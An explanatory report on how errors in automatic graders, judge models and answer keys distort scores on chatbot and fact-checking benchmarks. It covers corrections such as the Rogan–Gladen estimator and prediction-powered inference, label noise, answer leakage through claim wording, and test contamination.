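Which error matters more depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 90% of the time, lowering a by 10 points lowers its score by 9 points, while raising f by 10 points raises its score by only 1. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the sizes of these effects are swapped. As chatbots improve, wrongly rejected replies will therefore distort their scores more, and wrongly accepted ones less.

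This helps explain the pattern in Si and colleagues' results. The gap between the two graders was largest where the models did best. Where the models did worst, substring matching had few correct replies to reject, so the graders could differ by only a few points. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because data records produced almost as large a gap as the full conversations despite much lower scores. The models may have phrased their answers less like the answer key when they worked from data records.

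A grader's errors cancel out, leaving the overall score exactly right, whenever it wrongly rejects as many replies as it wrongly accepts.

### When only the level changes

Rearranging the equation shows what happens to the difference between two models:

measured score = f + (a − f) × p

If a and f are the same for every model, the measured score rises in a straight line with true accuracy. The grader moves every score and shrinks the differences between them, but the models stay in the same order as long as a is greater than f. With Llama 2 70B as the judge, a − f is 0.66, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.6 points.

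Aji and Cohn (2025) created this kind of distortion by their choice of scale in *LORAXBENCH*, a test covering 20 languages of Indonesia. For questions without a supporting passage, they compared substring matching with a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that scored each answer from 1 to 5. They divided the judge's score by 5, so a completely wrong answer still earned 0.2.

If a judge on this scale gives every correct answer a 5 and every wrong answer a 1, the measured score is 0.2 + 0.8 × p, where p is the true accuracy. In everyday Javanese, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 26.8% by substring matching and the small model BLOOMZ 1B got 0.4%. If those were their true accuracies, their measured scores would be 41.4% and 20.3%. The order would stay the same, but BLOOMZ would score about half as high as Gemini despite getting almost nothing right. Subtracting 1 from each 1-to-5 score and dividing by 4 would remove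 this effect.

Aji and Cohn found a similar trend with both graders, but they doubt that a judge is reliable in languages with little training text. If it isn't, a and f could differ between languages, and comparisons between languages would be less reliable than comparisons between models in one language.

The order reverses if a grader accepts a larger share of wrong replies than of correct ones. On the Great Wall replies, substring matching accepts a third of the correct replies (a = 1/3) and all of the wrong ones (f = 1). If those rates held for a larger test, a chatbot that was always right would score 33%, and one that was right half the time would score 67%. Four invented replies are weak evidence of how often this happens, but it could happen whenever wrong replies tend to include the answer key's word and correct replies tend to use other words.

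### When the ranking changes

The ranking can also change if a grader treats the models differently, as exact match did in Thakur and colleagues' test. Very few wrong trivia answers are identical to an accepted answer, so f is close to zero, and the exact-match score divided by the human score is a good estimate of a for each model. The estimates are 83% for Mistral 7B base, 76% for Llama 2 70B base, 64% for GPT-4 Turbo, 50% for Llama 2 70B chat and 0.4% for Llama 2 13B chat.

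Because of these differences, exact match put GPT-4 Turbo third, 5.5 points behind Llama 2 70B base, although human graders put it first by almost 8 points. Exact match also placed Llama 2 7B base well above Llama 2 70B chat, while human graders ranked the chat model higher. Human graders did find the chat versions less accurate than their base models, but exact match exaggerated the gap by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6. Someone who relied on exact match would conclude that training a model to chat destroys much of its knowledge.

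The same division for substring matching gives 70% to 82% across the nine models. These are upper limits because some wrong answers may have passed. Substring matching gave scores that were 10 to 22 points too low, but it ranked the models almost exactly as people did.

Thakur and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They averaged the results of five random draws of six models:

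| Grader | Rank correlation with people | Agreement with people on single answers (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Exact match | 0.67 | 0.47 |

(On all nine models at once, the scores above give 0.98 for substring matching and 0.78 for exact match.)

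Substring matching ranked the models at least as well as any judge, despite much weaker agreement on individual answers. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a cheap grader may be good enough if the aim is only to rank models. That seems right for models as far apart as these, whose true scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%. It is less convincing for today's leading models, which are often only a few points apart.

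Even the GPT-4 Turbo judge got one fairly clear comparison wrong, putting Llama 2 13B chat 2.5 points ahead of Mistral 7B chat when people put it 4.25 points behind. The Llama 3 8B judge made a much worse mistake. It scored Llama 2 13B chat at 82.75% and Mistral 7B base at 81.75%, although people scored Mistral 15 points higher. Llama 2 13B chat's answers seem to have been unusually likely to pass the judges, though they were also unusually likely to fail exact match.

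An average can hide changes of this kind. Si and colleagues compared the plain-English notes with the full conversations for each model. Averaged over the nine models, the notes were ahead by 8.8 points under substring matching and 7.9 under the judge, so the grader hardly seems to matter. For individual models it mattered more:

| Model | Advantage of the notes, substring matching | Advantage of the notes, judge | 95% interval for the judge |
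|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +17.0 | +24.0 | +17.6 to +30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.6 | +6.0 | −0.2 to +12.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −1.2 | −8.0 | −13.8 to −2.2 |

For every model, the same option scored higher under both grading methods. But a developer using GPT-5.2 Pro would have concluded from substring matching that the choice hardly mattered, and from the judge that the full conversations were clearly better. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the advantage was large under substring matching but could be due to chance under the judge.

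The same could easily happen in fact-checking. Suppose that chatbot A is right on 90% of claims and usually writes things like "This is a myth", while chatbot B is right on 80% and usually opens with "True" or "False". Substring matching might accept 30% of A's correct replies and 95% of B's, and 20% of the wrong replies from each. A judge might accept 95% of correct replies and 10% of wrong ones, whichever chatbot wrote them. With these invented rates, the scores would be:

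| | True accuracy | Substring matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90% | 29% | 86.5% |
| Chatbot B | 80% | 80% | 78% |

Substring matching gives chatbot B exactly the right score but makes the better chatbot look almost useless. Checking the grader only on B's replies would not reveal the problem, because B's overall score would be correct. To compare chatbots, a researcher therefore needs to know a and f for each one.

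### Graders on fact-checks themselves

No published study seems to grade the same free-text verdicts by substring matching, semantic grading and a judge model. The figures above come from factual questions, and the gaps are probably larger for verdicts, which are harder to grade by searching for a word. Two studies of fact-checks come fairly close, but neither compares ways of grading the verdict alone.

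Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, set judges' ratings beside the accuracy of the verdicts. They had 16 models break complex claims into parts, summarise evidence from a web search, and give a verdict with a justification. Four judge models compared the models' work in pairs, and a system like the one used to rank chess players turned the wins and losses into ratings. These are the results for seven of the models:

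| Model | Judges' rating | Rank by rating | Correct verdicts | Rank by correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1320 | 1 | 65.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1128 | 2 | 55.1% | joint 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1084 | 4 | 66.5% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1042 | 6 | 64.3% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 12 | 60.9% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 905 | 13 | 34.7% | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 842 | 16 | 51.8% | 13 |

The rank correlation between the two measures across all 16 models is about 0.68. The ratings imply that judges would prefer DeepSeek-R1's work to Llama 4 Maverick's about 77% of the time, even though Llama gave the right verdict more often.

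Lin and colleagues take such differences as evidence that accuracy alone doesn't fully measure a model's ability. The judges did assess more than the verdict, including how well the model divided up the claim and how clear and informative its justification was. But they may also have rewarded persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts, which are arguably worse for readers than clumsy ones. The ratings don't show how often the judges preferred the model with the wrong verdict, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

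Some of the differences may be noise. Each model was tested on only 200 to 245 claims, so the margin of error on each accuracy figure is six or seven points, and Llama's lead over DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance. The models were also not all tested on the same claims. Claude Sonnet 4's 34.7% is odd, because the claims were either true or false and random guessing would get about half of them right. Perhaps many of its replies gave no clear verdict and were counted as errors.

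The judges are only moderately reliable on this task. On 100 pairs that human experts also compared, the panel of four judges agreed with the experts 75% of the time, while one of the four, o4-mini, agreed 85% of the time on its own. The experts often disagreed with one another too, with an agreement score of 0.63, so part of the difficulty is that people value different things in a fact-check.

The other study concerns the explanation rather than the verdict. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, had Llama 3.1 8B label 350 PolitiFact claims "true", "half true" or "false" and explain each label. He then scored the explanations in four ways, each meant to measure whether an explanation sticks to the evidence:

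- G-Eval has a judge model rate the explanation from 1 to 5.
- UniEval uses a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality.
- FactCC uses a trained classifier to decide whether the evidence supports each sentence.
- QAGs turns each sentence into a question, answers it from the evidence, and computes how close the answer is to the original sentence.

The four scores were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.09. An explanation that did well on one measure was hardly more likely to do well on another, so researchers who used different measures could reach quite different conclusions about which explanations were good.

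None of the four measures was a useful guide to whether the verdict was right, either. The average G-Eval rating was 4.75 out of 5 when the label matched PolitiFact's and 4.88 when it didn't. UniEval also gave higher average scores to explanations of wrong labels (0.78 against 0.72), and the other two measures showed almost no difference. This isn't necessarily a fault in the measures, because an explanation can stick closely to the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

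Marinov also compared the model's explanations with those written by PolitiFact's journalists. FactCC had the strongest correlation, at 0.23, while G-Eval's was only 0.04. G-Eval gave most of the model's explanations nearly full marks and scored the journalists' lower. G-Eval's judge was the same small model that had written the explanations, so a stronger or independent judge might do better.

When Marinov added off-topic sentences to the explanations, the UniEval and FactCC scores clearly fell. Adding on-topic sentences with no support in the evidence did not clearly lower the scores on any of the four measures. This is the most worrying result for fact-checking, because readers are least likely to notice these errors.

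## How can errors in the grader and the answer key be found and corrected?

Researchers can correct a score by grading a random sample of replies by hand to estimate how often the grader errs. The corrected score is usually much less certain than the raw score appears, and it can mislead if the grader treats two models differently. Errors in the answer key need a separate check. In a 2025 study, about 16% of 1,749 test items had a wrong or debatable label, and fixing or removing those items moved one system from second place to fifth.

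### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Rearranging the equation for a measured score gives the model's true accuracy (p) from the score and the shares of correct replies (a) and wrong replies (f) that the grader accepts:

p = (score − f) / (a − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

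Suppose a judge model grades a chatbot's replies to 2,200 claims. People then grade 200 of the replies, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's grades. They mark 140 correct and 60 wrong. The judge accepted 133 of the 140 (a = 95%) and 18 of the 60 (f = 30%). On the other 2,000 replies, it gave the chatbot a score of 74%. The corrected accuracy is:

(0.74 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.677

So the chatbot's true accuracy is probably closer to 67.7% than 74%. The sample has to come from all the replies. Checking only the replies the judge rejected will find some of its mistakes, but calculating a or f also requires checking replies it accepted.

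The same judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct replies and 30% of wrong ones. The raw score it gives is too high for any model that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for any model that is right more often than that.

### How certain is the corrected score?

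The hand-graded sample is small, with only 140 correct replies to estimate a and 60 wrong ones to estimate f. If the example's values of 95% and 30% were exact, the 95% interval for the corrected accuracy would be about 3 points either side of 67.7%. Including the uncertainty in both estimates widens the margin to 7.5 points.

One way to include this uncertainty is by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. In a set of 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94. The researchers recalculated the corrected result 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and new random values for these two rates, and took the interval from the spread of the results. They had to assume that the rates were the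 same for all 65,704 pairs.

Lee and colleagues calculate the interval with a formula instead. In one of their examples, about 200 hand grades are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually easy because the judge's score equals its false acceptance rate, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and a score of 70%, the formula implies that a 10-point interval would take about 540 hand grades, even with an unlimited number of judge grades.

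The correction becomes unstable when a is close to f, because it divides by the difference between them. In the chatbot example, an error of one point in the score changes the corrected accuracy by about 1.5 points. If the judge accepted 55% of correct replies and 45% of wrong ones, the same error would change it by 10 points, and a score of 42% would imply an impossible accuracy of −30%. If a and f were equal, every model would get the same score on average, so accuracy could not be recovered from the score.

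### Do the hand grades need a judge at all?

In the example, people marked 140 of the 200 sampled replies correct, which gives an estimate of 70% for the chatbot's accuracy, with a margin of 6.4 points. This estimate is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen result, even though it does not use the 2,000 judge grades.

Lee and colleagues examined when the corrected score is better than a score based only on the same number of human grades. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at accepting correct replies and rejecting wrong ones has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often if the accuracy of the model being graded is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

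Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the hand grades. It starts from the judge's score on the replies that people did not grade, then subtracts the average amount by which the judge overrated the replies that they did:

p = score on the rest − (judge's score on the sample − human score on the sample)

In the example, the judge accepted 151 of the 200 sampled replies, or 75.5%, while people accepted 70%. The estimate is therefore 0.74 − (0.755 − 0.70) = 0.685.

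A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human score and uses the judge to adjust it:

p = human score on the sample + λ × (score on the rest − judge's score on the sample)

The number λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. For a useless judge it is close to zero, and the estimate is then just the human score. For the judge in the example it is about 0.67. These are the results of each method:

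| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 74.0% | ±1.9 |
| Human grades alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 67.7% | ±7.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 68.5% | ±5.2 |
| PPI++ | 69.0% | ±4.8 |

The raw score has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin reflects only chance in which claims were in the test. It doesn't account for the judge's tendency to accept wrong replies, which collecting more grades from the judge would not reduce.

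*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples, provided the hand-graded replies are a random sample of all replies. The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicting whether people would prefer Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The methods could use a random 10% of the human choices, 41 to 49 per comparison.

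The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost uninformative at 76 to 96 points wide, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The raw scores were worse still, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, their 90% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

PPI++ helped little in this test, though. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human choices alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were too inaccurate to add much, since a − f was only 0.14 to 0.46. Predicting which reply a person will like is also harder than comparing a verdict with a key. When GPT-4 Turbo graded trivia answers against a key, a − f was 0.79.

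An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that it can work when the hand-graded replies come from a different set, as long as a and f are the same in both. Suppose the 200 hand-graded replies came from an older chatbot that was right only 40% of the time. The same judge would overrate those replies by 16 points on average, because more of them are wrong and it accepts 30% of wrong replies. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 16 points and put the new chatbot at 58%, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 67.7%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator for this reason. For most fact-checking tests, drawing a new sample from the replies in question and using PPI++ is better.

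### When the rates differ between models

Reusing a and f for a new model saves a lot of hand-grading, but it is risky because these rates can differ between models. Exact match, for example, accepted 83% of one model's correct trivia answers and 0.4% of another's. The rates vary less when a judge model does the grading, but they can still differ enough to change which of two models scores higher.

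Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges graded both models, and Fiedler estimated the difference in several ways:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge (95% interval) | Gemma 4 31B as judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
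| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the same rates for both models made the error much larger. This correction divides the raw difference by a − f, so it widens the gap without changing which model is ahead. The judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. With Mistral Large as the judge, a − f was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3.

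Separate rates solved that problem but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimates were almost three times the true difference. A judge this poor for one of the models can't support a fair comparison, so it makes sense to find a better judge or grade more replies by hand.

Fiedler recommends reporting a − f for each model, along with an interval for the difference between the two models' values. If that interval excludes zero, the models should not share rates. If it includes zero, that is only weak evidence that they can. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the true gap between the models was 0.3 points, but the shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6.

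### Finding errors in the answer key

Even a perfect grader gives a wrong score if the key is wrong. If the key's errors are independent of the model's, they affect the score as a poor grader's errors would. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of true-or-false claims. A model that is always right will score 90%. One that is right 80% of the time will score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, where the second term is the points it gains when it and the key are both wrong. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16, but the better model still ranks first.

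In real datasets, people tend to mislabel claims that are hard or ambiguous, and these are also hard for models. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, searched for labeling errors in 14 datasets that test whether a document supports a statement. They first had a model remove statements that were too vague to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". They then took 1,749 items, about half of them labeled "supported".

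Checking an item by hand took about four minutes, so they used models to decide which ones people should read:

1. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a verdict on every item and explained it. The researchers kept the 40% of items on which at least one model disagreed with the key.
2. A judge model checked whether each explanation was complete, logical and faithful to the evidence. Only 344 items passed all three checks.
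3. Two of the study's authors read each of these items and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

Of the 344 items where a model disagreed with the key and its explanation passed the checks, the key was wrong on 117 and another 159 were debatable. The model was clearly wrong on the other 68. The key was therefore wrong or debatable 80% of the time. Many of the debatable items lacked context or had vague wording. One depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both referred to Manchester United.

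Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and published the 1,590 clear items as ClearFacts. The 159 debatable ones became a separate set, GrayFacts. The table shows macro F1 for six of the nine systems they ranked, with the rank among all nine in brackets:

| System | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.760 (1) | 0.860 (1) | 0.267 (2) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.734 (2) | 0.812 (5) | 0.309 (1) |
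| o1 | 0.727 (3) | 0.854 (2) | 0.094 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 0.708 (4) | 0.829 (3) | 0.087 (7) |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 0.697 (5) | 0.817 (4) | 0.111 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.590 (9) | 0.672 (9) | 0.135 (3) |

Cleaning raised every system's score by 8 to 13 points. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, gained the least and fell from second place to fifth. The other eight systems stayed in the same order, so the evidence that label errors distort rankings comes from one system.

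The method may also have favoured some systems over others. It could not find an error in the key if all four models made the same mistake. Seo and colleagues sensibly left those models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may share some of their judgements. Checking a random sample of the items on which all four models agreed with the key would have shown how much this matters.

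Scores on GrayFacts are very low partly because of how the researchers chose the items. They used the original labels as the key and included only items where at least one of four strong models had disagreed with the label. A model that reasons like those four was bound to score badly, which probably explains much of why o1 did worse than the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85% of ClearFacts items but only 69% of GrayFacts items, which is better evidence of ambiguity than the low scores.

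Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out vague statements and did not read every remaining item.

### How large a gap could label noise explain?

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested simple programs, language models and two leading fact-checking systems on four datasets, then sampled 40 verdicts that disagreed with the answer key. Two annotators classified each one as a real mistake by the system, a mistake in the key or a debatable case. Both annotators put 38% of the sample in one of the last two groups. The researchers conclude that label noise alone could explain score gaps of less than about five points.

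The caution is reasonable, but the evidence for the exact figure of 38% is weak. It comes from 15 of 40 cases, so the underlying share could easily be anywhere from about 24% to 53%. Both annotators were language models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may share mistaken beliefs. Even so, they agreed on only 72% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.55.

The sample also contained only verdicts that disagreed with the key, so it can't show how often a system got credit for matching a wrong label. The paper says the sample does not estimate noise across the datasets, and it does not explain how the 38% leads to a five-point threshold. A better estimate would need people to check a random sample from each dataset, including verdicts that matched the key.

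### Tests that can be passed without checking anything

Even with a correct key and a good grader, a test can't reliably measure fact-checking if it gives its answers away. In SciClaimEval's development file, for example, the supported version of each claim came first. Hints in the wording are harder to notice, but a simple program can find them.

Usmanova and colleagues trained a basic classifier to predict the verdict from the words of the claim alone. They compared it with systems such as SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition, which searches for evidence. These are the macro F1 scores:

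| Dataset | Random guessing | Classifier that sees only the claim | SANCTUARY, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| SciFact | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, the classifier easily beat a system that looked for evidence. This is partly because the wording of the claims is a good guide to their labels, and partly because the search results were often misleading. Llama 3.1 8B got 53% of the claims right without evidence and 28% with it. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system can check a claim against sources. A high score on SciFact is much stronger evidence, because the classifier did only slightly better than guessing there.

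TruthfulQA, a widely used test about common misconceptions, has a similar problem. In its current version, each of 790 questions comes with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six features of the answers:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its length in words
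- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is.

The classifier never saw the questions and had no information about the world, but it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations was the most useful clue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Negation helps because the questions ask about misconceptions, so the true answer is often "No". A model that simply preferred negative answers would therefore get a higher score than its knowledge justifies.

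Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small language model, trained to pick the true answer without seeing the question, was right 83% of the time. This is less worrying than it sounds because some of that accuracy probably reflects real knowledge, since an answer such as "No, the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon" can be checked without the question. Such knowledge can't explain the six-feature classifier's accuracy.

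The same six features predicted the correct answers even better on some of the 13 other datasets in the study. In HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers, the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a program could do very well by choosing the shorter answer. FEVER had a weaker but detectable pattern.

To repair TruthfulQA, the researchers removed the pairs that helped the classifier most until it did barely better than chance, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the smaller set as on the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the hints seem to have had little effect on the ranking.

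### When the model has seen the test

A model may also have learned a test's answers during training. In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) measured how much this could help by training GPT-4o mini on test material. On claims based on recent posts on X, the model's score, which combines accuracy with how often it cited at least three sources, was 0.62 before this training. The score was 0.68 after training on all of the test material without labels and 0.85 after training on it with labels. Training on articles about similar topics did not help.

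The paper's statement that contamination inflates performance "by up to 23%" is based on the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. That rise shows what could happen if a company trained a model on an entire test and its answers. It is not an estimate of how much any released model has benefited, which is probably less in most cases.

Xu and Yan look for memorised answers by replacing real names with invented ones, such as "Pfizer" with "VaxGen". GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 3 points higher on the altered claims than on the originals before full training with labels, and 18 points lower afterwards. A drop doesn't prove that a model has seen the test, because changing the names also prevents it from using real knowledge about Pfizer. Using claims newer than the model, as Full Fact did, is a simpler way to avoid memorised answers.

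### What a report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting scores from judge models, most of which concerns the correction and its uncertainty. For a fact-checking test, readers also need to know about the claims, the key and the conditions. A useful report would state:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, the full prompt and what the model could search (adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's macro F1 on ClearFacts from 0.83 to 0.87)
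- where the claims came from, how old they were, and whether the model could find published fact-checks of them
- the verdict scale, including the treatment of half-true claims
- the scores of a program that always gives the most common verdict and of a classifier that sees only the claim
- how many replies were refusals or unreadable, and how they affected the score
- the grading rules, or the judge's version and rubric
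- a and f for each model, with the number of hand-graded replies behind each rate
- whether the score is raw or corrected, by which method, and which kinds of uncertainty its interval covers
- how many items in the key someone checked, and how many were wrong or debatable.

Publishing the replies makes up for many omissions because other researchers can then regrade the replies. When a − f is small or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

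The part about grading can be short. For the invented chatbot above, it could read: "Accuracy was 69% (95% interval 64% to 74%), corrected with PPI++ from a judge's score of 74%. People graded 200 random replies. The judge accepted 133 of the 140 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones."
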